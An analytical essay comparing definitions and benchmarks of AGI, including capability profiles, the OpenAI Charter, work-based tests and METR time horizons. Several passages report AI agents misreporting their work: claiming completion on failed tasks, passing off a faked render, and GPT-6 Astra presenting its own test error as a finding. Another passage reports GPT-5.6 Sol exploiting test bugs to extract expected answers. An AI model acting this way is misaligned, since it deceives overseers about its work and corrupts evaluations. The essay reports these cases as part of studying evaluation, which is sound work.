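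Morris and colleagues do not set the share of tasks a system must be able to do, but they expect it to be very high and below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. Yet they also write that, to show that a system is not an AGI at a given level, a tester only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Read strictly, this allows no exceptions. To deal with this, they suggest that a benchmark should be "living", with testers adding tasks until the remaining failures are too specialised or odd to matter in practice. This is sensible, but somebody still has to judge which failures matter, and they do not provide such a benchmark themselves.

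### Skilled adults or the median adult?

Genewein and colleagues define AGI as the level of the median person and call it "Competent", dropping the word "skilled". Their wording is deliberately informal, but the omission makes a large difference.

Suppose a share *s* of adults has some skill, and everyone who has it outperforms everyone who lacks it. A system that matches the median skilled adult then outperforms a share 1 − *s*/2 of all adults.

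| Adults who have the skill | Adults whom a Competent system outperforms | The median adult |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | Has the skill |
| Half | 75% | Is on the borderline |
| One in 20 | 97.5% | Lacks the skill |
| One in 1,000 | 99.95% | Lacks the skill |

The two readings agree on tasks that everyone can do. But the median adult is unskilled at tasks that few people can do, and a system that matches an unskilled person counts as "Emerging" on the grid. A system could therefore be Emerging at law, medicine, programming and every other specialist field and still be AGI in Genewein and colleagues' sense, as long as it matched people at enough everyday tasks.

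Whether a system is compared with skilled adults or with the median adult also changes which tasks are hard. Matching skilled adults at professional tasks is difficult, but matching the median adult at them is very easy, so a system that falls short of the median adult will do so on tasks that nearly anyone can do.

Such failures have become rare in the best models, but they still happen. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions chosen to be easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right in a single attempt. When a model had to succeed every time, across repeated attempts and closely related questions, the average for these five fell to 85.8%. Much of that fall seems to come from small error rates compounding, since a model that is right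 97% of the time will get four independent attempts all right only about 89% of the time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text. Turning these figures into a percentile would also require knowing how often people get the same questions wrong.

Shane Legg calls the lower bar "Minimal AGI", meaning an AI that can do the cognitive tasks a typical person can do, and gives a probability and a date for reaching it. Legg was describing AGI in similar words in the early 2000s, and Morris and colleagues, Legg among them, thought that description fitted their Competent level best. Read plainly, though, it is closer to the median adult than to the median professional. Minimal AGI may be stricter than Genewein and colleagues' version in one way, because it seems to require all the things a typical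 person can do, whereas they require most. Proving a famous theorem, which a typical person cannot do, brings a system no closer to Minimal AGI if it still miscounts mugs.

### A profile in place of a level

Burnell and colleagues, another DeepMind team that includes Morris and Legg, compare a system with adults who have finished secondary school, one mental faculty at a time. Eight of their ten faculties are building blocks:

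- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

Their procedure has three stages. Testers first give the system many tasks for each faculty, using varied formats and preferably tasks that no developer has seen. An outside auditor checks the results. A large, representative sample of people then does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the testers plot the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty.

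Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten faculties can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true for each faculty separately, but not for all ten together. Suppose that scores on each faculty follow a bell curve and that any two faculties have a correlation of 0.5. Only one person in eleven would then be below the median on all ten faculties, and the other ten people would each outperform a system at exactly the median on at least one. Only one person in eleven would also be above the median on all ten, so a system that achieved this would already have an unusually even set of abilities.

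The claim is much safer at the 99th percentile. At most 1% of people outperform the system on any one faculty, so at most 10% outperform it on at least one of the ten. The system therefore matches or outperforms at least 90% of people on all ten.

The paper plots profiles only for three hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues write that good tests are still largely missing for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They add that many of the good tests for other faculties are public, so the questions may have been in a model's training data.

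### Ten abilities at ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* scores real AI systems. It defines AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". To decide which abilities this covers, Hendrycks and colleagues used the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which most major intelligence tests now draw on. Psychologists developed the theory through factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well and treats each group as a sign of an underlying ability.

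The definition takes ten broad abilities from this tradition and gives each 10% of the total score, so that breadth counts for more than strength in one area. The table gives one example of the tests for each ability, along with the scores out of ten for GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
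| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a card-sorting rule from feedback alone | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
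| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability is divided into separately marked parts, and scores can vary as much between these parts as between abilities. GPT-5 earned all four marks for recognising speech and two of three for its voice, but none for telling speech sounds apart, keeping a rhythm or judging music. In retrieval, it earned four of six marks for producing ideas quickly and none of the four for avoiding invented facts. One question used to test for invented facts is about Napoleon's key strategy in a South African campaign that never took place. GPT-5's three marks for speed were for reading, writing and simple arithmetic. It scored nothing on the other seven speed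 tests, which include reaction times, partly because it was slow with pictures and sound.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks behind these marks and give examples, but don't set a fixed list of questions, so anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available. This makes the score harder to inflate by training on the questions and easier to keep up to date, though two careful graders can arrive at different totals.

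The marks also don't come from testing a sample of well-educated adults. Burnell and colleagues list this definition among earlier efforts that lack robust comparisons with human performance. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every tested ability, which is more than a college degree implies. Few people are above average at everything, so many graduates would presumably score below 100%, though nobody knows by how much.

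The definition's official website gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the systems of late 2026 have no official total. After Huang's announcement in September 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who co-wrote the definition, pointed to ten requirements from a bet instead of the definition's ten abilities, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Forrester objects that several of those requirements describe something closer to superintelligence.

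A newer model could gain points where GPT-5 lost them. GPT-5 lost 43 points: ten for memory storage, seven for speed, six each for working memory, retrieval and vision, four for hearing, three for reasoning and one for general knowledge. The famous proofs of 2026 would not add any points, because GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics.

### What a zero does to the total

GPT-5 scores zero for storing new long-term memories, which lowers its total by only ten points. A system with the same defect that was perfect at everything else would score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that such a system would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

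Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that the defect is easy to overlook because developers work around it. A model can take in a lot of text at once, so users give it the relevant documents again in each session. This is expensive and fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience. Similarly, a search engine can hide a model's unreliable recall of facts. They call these workarounds "capability contortions".

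A different average would make the zero impossible to overlook. The ordinary, or arithmetic, mean adds the ten scores and divides by ten. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the tenth root. With each ability as a percentage, GPT-5's results are:

- arithmetic mean: (90 + 100 + 100 + 70 + 40 + 0 + 40 + 40 + 60 + 30) ÷ 10 = 57
- geometric mean: (90 × 100 × 100 × 70 × 40 × 0 × 40 × 40 × 60 × 30)^(1/10) = 0

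A geometric mean gives a system an overall score of zero if it has nine perfect abilities and lacks the tenth. It can also rise sharply when a missing ability improves slightly. If GPT-5 scored one out of ten for memory storage instead of zero, its arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 58%, while its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 49%.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise. Both means belong to one family:

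AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, and p controls how far strong abilities can make up for weak ones. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which weak scores pull down further. As p falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages the results over all p from −1 to 1 to get the final score.

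| p | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic) | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric) | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic) | 0% | 0% |
| **Average over the range** | **7%** | **24%** |

The 58% is one point higher than the total in *A Definition of AGI*. The 16% would be zero, since a product that includes a zero is zero, but Fourati replaces a zero with one millionth to keep the calculation from breaking down. This arbitrary number largely determines the result. For the marks in the ten-ability table, a floor of one millionth of full marks gives a geometric mean of 15%, while one thousandth would give 31% and one billionth 8%.

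The final score of 24% is more robust, because a true zero would lower it by only a point or two, but it depends on the range of p. Averaging from 0 to 1 instead of from −1 to 1 would give GPT-5 about 45%, and Fourati justifies the wider range only by saying that it is strict without being too strict.

As further support, Fourati notes that GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because the puzzle scores are on a different scale from those two figures, and a slightly easier set of puzzles could have produced scores closer to 58%.

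The same problem arises within each ability. When Fourati applies the geometric mean to the parts, GPT-5's score for reasoning falls from 70% to 19% if the parts keep their weights, and its 60% for hearing falls almost to zero because the model cannot keep a rhythm. The more finely one divides an ability, the more zeros one is likely to find. This standard has the absurd implication that a person with no sense of rhythm has almost no auditory ability and a deaf person has almost no general intelligence.

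A zero in one ability should count heavily when other abilities depend on it. It is plausible that other abilities depend on memory storage, because a system that retains nothing cannot learn a job or build on last month's work, but not that they depend on musical judgement. No average of the ten scores can distinguish between these cases, because the scores don't show which abilities depend on which. Fourati is right that 57% overstates GPT-5's abilities, but the profile of separate scores shows this better than another total does.

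### Is "human" a fixed point?

*The Relativity of AGI* objects that people differ too much for "human-level" to mean anything. It also argues that people are not general either, because they are adapted to a narrow range of surroundings and fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for a machine. Naming a reference group does not answer this second argument. The paper concludes that a claim that a system is AGI has no meaning until someone specifies the set of tasks, how often each one comes up, how to score success and what resources the system may use.

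This demand is reasonable, and a definition can largely meet it. The ten-ability score describes its tasks, weights and marks, though it is vague about how much time and computing a system may use. The *Levels of AGI* framework specifies how to score a task but leaves the list of tasks open. Both only need to describe a range of things that people do, which doesn't require people to be general in some absolute sense.

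The choice of weights remains a weakness. If memory storage counted for 30% of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44%. If general knowledge, literacy and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven shared the remaining 40%, it would score 74%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that equal weights are one of many reasonable choices.

*The Relativity of AGI* also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can cost a system its status as AGI. How serious this is depends on what counts as small. Replacing 1% of the tasks can lower a system's pass rate by at most one percentage point, which matters only if the system is already close to the threshold. Slightly changing every task, such as by rewording all the questions, could lower the pass rate far more. Rewording is therefore a good test, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend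 it to check whether a model has merely memorised the answers.

The paper's broadest result is that no computable procedure can certify AGI both completely and without error. But the same limit applies to nearly any interesting claim about what a program will do. Examiners have never had a perfect procedure for testing people either, so they ask a sample of questions and accept some risk of being wrong.

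### Tests designed for people

A more serious objection is that the tests may not measure the same thing in a language model as in a person. In people, a small working memory tends to limit reasoning, so a psychologist can learn something about reasoning from how many items someone can hold in mind. A language model has the whole list of items in its input, so its ability to repeat or sort them may reveal little about its other abilities. GPT-4's marks suggest this, since it got full marks for working memory with text and none for on-the-spot reasoning, which would be a very strange combination in a person.

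Morris and colleagues had already written that many psychological tests may not be valid for computers, and that researchers should check them before using them in a benchmark. Hendrycks and colleagues respond to this problem in part by saying that passing a particular set of questions is necessary but not sufficient, because a system must be able to do the task in general. Burnell and colleagues want several differently structured tasks for each faculty, so that a quirk in one task cannot decide the result.

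These precautions help against leaked questions and question formats that happen to suit the machine, but they don't show that a machine's abilities divide into the same ten groups as a person's. The groups in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory come from correlations among people's scores, and a different population could produce different groups. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research in which AI systems' scores on various tests rose with the computing used to train them. That might be a machine version of the common factor in human intelligence, or it might equally show that companies which spend more on training get models that are better at most things. Either way, it doesn't support these ten abilities in particular.

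The two lists of ten abilities differ. Burnell and colleagues list attention, metacognition and social cognition separately. Hendrycks and colleagues spread social skills over several abilities and list mathematics and speed separately. Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure speed but leave it off their list because a computer's response time also depends on its hardware and network. Leaving speed out of Hendrycks and colleagues' score would raise GPT-5's average from 57% to 60%.

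### Bodies and jobs

Both frameworks deliberately leave out physical skill. Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure mental ability rather than the quality of a system's limbs and senses. Everyday usage supports them, since people don't ordinarily think that a mathematician who becomes paralysed has lost any general intelligence. Morris and colleagues are more cautious, and allow that a system may need experience of the physical world to do some mental tasks well. If so, the lack of a body would indirectly lower a system's score on a test of mental tasks.

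Leaving out economic skill matters more, because a system could score 100% and still be unable to work as an accountant or an air traffic controller. The ten abilities cover what a good general education provides, not the specialised knowledge those jobs require. Hendrycks and colleagues use a different term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. They add that money is a poor sign of intelligence, since the iPhone has earned billions but is not intelligent.

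The exclusion is consistent, but it limits what employers and governments can learn from a score. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that plans badly to struggle with long projects, but they acknowledge that researchers have yet to establish how much each faculty matters in practical work. Until then, the only way to find out whether AI can do a particular job is to test it on that job.

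## AGI as outperforming people at paid work

In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Almost every word of this definition is open to interpretation. OpenAI also promises in the Charter that if another safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it, typically once the project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. For several years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology also depended on whether AGI had arrived. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model probably marked the onset of AGI (Franzen, 2026, *Welcome to the AGI era*).

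### The wording of the Charter

The Charter gives no measure of autonomy. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article in Chinese, describes an OpenAI demonstration in which two models had to build a job-search website for someone changing careers. The older model worked for 13 minutes and 15 seconds without saying anything and delivered a finished site. GPT-6 Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving to. If autonomy means minutes without interruption, the older model was more autonomous, although a good web designer would have asked the same question as GPT-6 Astra. It makes more sense to count the time a person has to spend supervising the system, including checking the result, because even a system that runs unaided for a week saves no time if checking its work takes as long as doing it.

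"Systems" is plural, so a collection of separate programs, each better than people at one occupation, could fit the wording even if none of them was general. The AGI Society warns against adding up abilities in this way, because a single AI system may not be able to do everything that several can do between them.

"Outperform humans" could mean doing work better, faster, or more cheaply, and the phrase doesn't specify which humans. The natural comparison is with the typical person in a job, but that person increasingly works with AI. An accountant who uses a good model is harder to outperform than one who doesn't, and becomes harder to outperform as models improve. On the strictest reading, a system outperforms people only when a person using it can do no better than the system alone. Genewein and colleagues considered almost the same condition as a definition of superintelligence but rejected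 it because it might be too hard to meet.

The Charter doesn't exclude physical work, and nurses, cooks and builders all do economically valuable work. If desk work earns 45% of all wages in a country, software without a body cannot meet the definition. If desk work earns 55%, such software can meet it by outperforming people at about 91% of desk work, measured by wages. The same software could therefore count as AGI in one country but not in another, because desk work's share of wages differs between countries.

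Automation also changes pay. Around 1800 most people worked on farms. Machinery now does much of that work, and farm work has become a small part of the economy. If assessors always use the current wage bill, work that machines do cheaply gradually drops out of the count, and work that people still do better replaces it. To avoid this, assessors would have to fix the list of work at some date, much as Genewein and colleagues fixed their experts' technology at 2010.

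### Nine tasks in ten

"Most" can refer to tasks, jobs or wages. Suppose every job consists of ten tasks, and a system beats the typical worker at nine of them but cannot do the tenth. The tenth task might be calming an angry customer in one job and inspecting a roof in another.

| How to count | Share of work | "Most"? |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 90% | Yes |
| Whole jobs | 0% | No |
| Wages, if every task earns the same | 90% | Yes |
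| Wages, if the missing task earns 60% of the pay | 40% | No |

None of these counts reliably predicts what would happen to the workers. If all ten tasks take equal time and the one the system cannot do is easy to separate, a firm with ten employees could have one of them do that task for everybody and lay off the other nine, even though the system cannot do the whole job. But if the missing task depends on the other nine, as arguing a case in court depends on having prepared it, the firm may keep all ten employees and take on more cases.

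In a 2005 paper quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis*, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", and Nilsson would measure progress by the fraction of these jobs they can do. In the example above, the fraction would stay at zero until the system mastered the missing tasks, and could then jump to 100%. Surveys of AI researchers have since used a similar count of occupations.

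MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) calls the employment test more demanding than Goertzel's "robot college student test", in which a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as people do and earns a degree. The employment test is also broader than the Charter's definition, since it covers the jobs people ordinarily do, including manual ones, instead of most of the valuable work. It is easier in another respect, because a machine only has to do each job acceptably, not outperform anyone. Nilsson also saw the problem with plural "systems", which is that a collection of special-purpose programs might automate many jobs, so he argued for building general systems that could learn and be taught any of them.

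### Tests made of real work

Nobody has tested AI on most jobs, or even on a representative sample of whole jobs. Researchers instead test pieces of work, and the scores depend heavily on how they define success.

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval comes closest to testing the Charter's definition. Experts compare an AI's work with a professional's on realistic tasks from many occupations in the US economy. The benchmark includes only occupations in which at least 60% of the tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, are digital, so it leaves physical work aside. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* reports that GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry experts shortly after the benchmark's release. But OpenAI gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) noted, even though OpenAI associated this model with the onset of AGI.

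In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP. Their benchmark, GDPx, leaves out government and real estate and has 206 tasks from fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading. This selection makes sense for tracking the best models, but it is worse than choosing by share of GDP for testing the Charter's definition, because "most economically valuable work" includes the fields where expensive models are not worth their price.

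The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on complete freelance projects in fields including architecture, 3D design, video, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rate of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, or 38 of 240 projects. The best system scored 2.5% when the index came out less than a year earlier.

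Some of that rise probably comes from better test conditions. The newer models had a desktop with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised their drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times the usual amount, because it costs more to run.

The index also shows that such work is hard to check. One client wanted renders of a redesigned bathroom based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a malformed model and had an image generator draw an attractive picture instead. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to notice this. The Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%.

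*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests agents on office work that spans several programs. In each task, the agent must complete a request in a small simulated company without asking anyone a question. In one task described on Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the agent must record a sale and notify the right team. Three customers have nearly identical names, the spreadsheets contain outdated exchange rates and customer categories, and the agent has to find the email containing the rules on whom to notify. The customer's parent company also has an unresolved complaint, so the agent must message a second team. The agent passes only if all six conditions hold at the end, three of which forbid messages to the wrong teams.

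In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that the model scored 41.4%, compared with 18.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The strict scoring makes the models' work look worse than it is. An agent that met each of six conditions 86% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 40% of its tasks. Newer models have since done better. The best scores on Zapier's leaderboard now range from 43% in human resources to 68% in marketing and operations, though no single model holds all of them. The scoring uses fixed criteria and doesn't compare models with people, who would presumably fall into some of the same traps.

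Whether agents count as "highly autonomous" depends partly on how they fail, because a manager who cannot trust an agent's report that it has finished a task has to check all of its work. In one analysis of older models, the agent had reported finishing the task in between 72% and 91% of each model's failures.

The research institute Epoch AI tests models on its own employees' work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the top score of 65%. Their work met 65% of the criteria by which Epoch would judge an employee's, but all of it would have needed revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

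*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others in November. None met the standard for an employee, although the two named in the title led Epoch's index of general capabilities. This is good evidence that high benchmark scores do not yet mean a model can replace a researcher. It is weaker evidence about AI and work in general, partly because Epoch removes tasks that models have mastered. Once Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, Epoch dropped that task from the test and partly automated it in daily work.

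Running a business is closer to a whole job than any of these tests. Huxiu mentions a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran on its own. The shop lost $62,000 in four months, though new shops with human managers often lose money too. The AI also approved staff leave without thinking it through and fell behind on the rent, which most human managers would have known was due.

### METR's time horizon

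The research organisation METR measures how long a task can be before AI becomes unreliable at it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, the time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time:

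P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

- P is the agent's chance of success.
- t is the time that a human expert needs for the task.
- h is the 50% time horizon, since P is one half when t equals h.
- k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model can run. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people.

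*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, at about 12 hours. Huxiu reports that GPT-6's horizon falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%, but these figures almost certainly belong to Opus 4.6. The 12 hours match METR's figure for Opus 4.6, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary of METR's data from October 2026, has no entry for GPT-5.5 or later frontier models.

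With those two figures, k is about 0.59, and the formula gives horizons for stricter requirements as well.

| Required success | Longest task, in human time | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | Reported |
| 80% | 70 minutes | Reported |
| 90% | 18 minutes | Calculated from the curve |
| 99% | 19 seconds | Calculated from the curve |

Raising the requirement from 50% to 80% shortens the horizon by a factor of about ten. For GPT-5 the drop was smaller, from 2 hours 17 minutes to 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Metavert infers from METR's trends that the 50% horizon is a roughly constant multiple of the 80% horizon. These two models don't fit that very well, but the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The last row of the table is only an illustration, because METR does not publish a 99% horizon.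 Measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

According to Metavert, horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023. At that rate, if the 50% horizon stays ten times as long as the 80% horizon, the 80% horizon would reach 12 hours about 14 months after the 50% horizon did.

An agent with a 50% success rate may also be much more reliable on some tasks than on others. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks the agent always completes could hand those over immediately, but running the agent again would not help with the tasks it always fails.

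METR gives three reasons why even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. The human times come from people who are new to the project, and an experienced employee would often be much faster. The tasks cover only a few technical fields. They also have clear instructions and results that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

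The Center for AI Safety tried to calculate time horizons from the Remote Labor Index and found that the method did not work, because projects that took professionals longer were no harder for the models. METR, however, found similar exponential trends in several fields outside software, with very different horizons in each. The two findings are compatible because longer tasks can be harder within each field, yet the pattern disappears in a mixture of fields if many of the long projects are in fields where AI is strong. For example, current models cannot transcribe a short piece of music but can finish in minutes programming work that takes people hours. A single horizon for "economically valuable work" would therefore mean very little.

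Cheating is another problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited bugs in the test, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these runs. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate.

### Transformative AI

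A definition can also be based only on AI's effects on the world, regardless of its abilities. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, popularised the term "transformative AI" in 2016 for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition doesn't require a reference group or a list of tasks. A narrow system that only invented materials could qualify if it invented enough of them, but a system better than everyone at everything would not qualify while it remained unused.

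In a 2020 report on AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra made the threshold more precise by requiring the world economy to grow ten times as fast. Growth of 3% a year would rise to 30%, cutting the economy's doubling time from about 23 years to less than three. Cotra also assumed that people use the software wherever it would be profitable. This largely removes the problem of slow adoption, but it turns the definition back into one about ability, and applying it requires estimating an effect that nobody can observe yet.

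Slow adoption can delay a system's economic effect by decades. Suppose a new system can outperform people at 60% of all paid work, and each year firms hand over another twentieth of that work. The system meets the Charter's definition on its first day, but it does only 6% of all paid work after two years and takes 20 years to reach the full 60%. Similarly, factories could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but the motors had their largest effect on American productivity in the 1920s, after firms had rebuilt their factories around them.

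AI has had only a modest economic effect so far, even though, as Epoch AI points out, models matched experts on GDPval. This may also be because organizations are slow to change their habits. Hong and colleagues suggest instead that the models are not yet good enough. Work that meets 65% of the criteria still needs a person to find and fix the mistakes. Once a model could make acceptable charts, Epoch quickly handed over part of that work. But a small institute that studies AI can probably change its habits faster than a hospital or a bank can, so both explanations may be right in different places.

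Employment figures are also inconclusive. A Huxiu article cites a European Central Bank survey in which firms that used AI intensively were more likely to add staff. It also reports that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19% lower than expected. These findings are compatible, since firms can hire more people overall and still need fewer beginners.

### Is paid work a good measure of intelligence?

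There are good reasons to doubt that performance at paid work is a good measure of general intelligence. Wages depend on scarcity, licensing and custom as well as on how much thought a job requires. A bright ten-year-old learns new things all the time but could do almost no paid jobs, and raising children at home is demanding but unpaid. If a law required a human signature on every tax return, a system might no longer be able to do an accountant's whole job, though its intelligence would be unchanged. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI differently from the Charter, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Such systems could still be unable to do most paid work if they lacked bodies or legal permission.

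*Beyond the Turing Test*, an essay on human-level AI, argues that the key question is now whether AI can "hold down a job", rather than whether it can think. This is surely right for workers, employers and finance ministers, who need to know how AI will affect wages and staffing. They could not learn that from a perfect score on an intelligence test. Jobs also require abilities that short tests tend to miss, such as remembering last month's decisions, noticing that an instruction makes no sense and admitting that something went wrong. GPT-6 Astra's botched experiment at Epoch is an example of the last.

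The reply shows that paid work is important, but not that it measures intelligence. Failing at a job is weak evidence against a system's intelligence, because the system may only lack hands or a licence. Succeeding at most jobs would be much stronger evidence of intelligence, provided that one system did them all and kept up as they changed, since it could hardly do this without learning. A collection of programs that each did one job could have the same effect on employment for a while with far less intelligence.

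Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, avoids part of the problem by asking only whether AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. Mollick acknowledges that this leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. This narrower definition is easier to test and closer to what people usually mean by intelligence, but a system could meet it and still be unable to do anyone's job.

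## AGI as learning new skills as efficiently as a human

Tests of mental ability and of paid work measure what a system can already do. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued that such tests reveal little about intelligence, because developers can make a system skilled at a task without making it better at learning.

Developers can make a system skilled at a task by building in the solution, as Deep Blue's programmers did with much of its chess knowledge, or by training it on large amounts of data. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat the world champions in 2019 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. It could play only a fraction of the game's characters, and within days of its public release some teams had found ways to beat it repeatedly. A person who plays that well after a few thousand hours has learned far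 more from each hour. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill at unfamiliar tasks a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience.

### Chollet's measure

In simplified form, the measure is:

Intelligence = average over all tasks of [ w × θ × GD / (P + E) ]

- The tasks are those in some chosen range. For human-like intelligence, they are tasks that people can learn.
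- θ is the level of skill that the system has to reach, and w is how much the assessor values reaching it.
- GD, the generalization difficulty, is the share of the solution that practice does not reveal. It is 0 if whatever works in practice also works in the test.
- P, the priors, is the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts practising.
- E, the experience, is the relevant information that the system receives during practice, relative to the information in the solution. A fact counts again each time it reaches a system that has not yet absorbed it, so E can exceed 1 for a slow learner.

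Suppose two systems learn a new card game and end up winning equally often. To keep the arithmetic simple, let w × θ = 1.

| System | GD | P | E | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 |
| Slow learner | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.6 / 3.0 = 0.2 |

An exam that tested only their play could not distinguish them. If programmers wrote most of the strategy into the slow learner, raising P to 0.9, it might need as little practice as the quick one but would still score only 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. If the practice games included every possible position, GD and both scores would be zero, because memorising answers takes no intelligence in this sense.

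Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly because, like the Legg–Hutter score, they depend on the lengths of shortest programs. The formula also leaves out computing time and energy, which Chollet mentioned as other kinds of efficiency one could measure.

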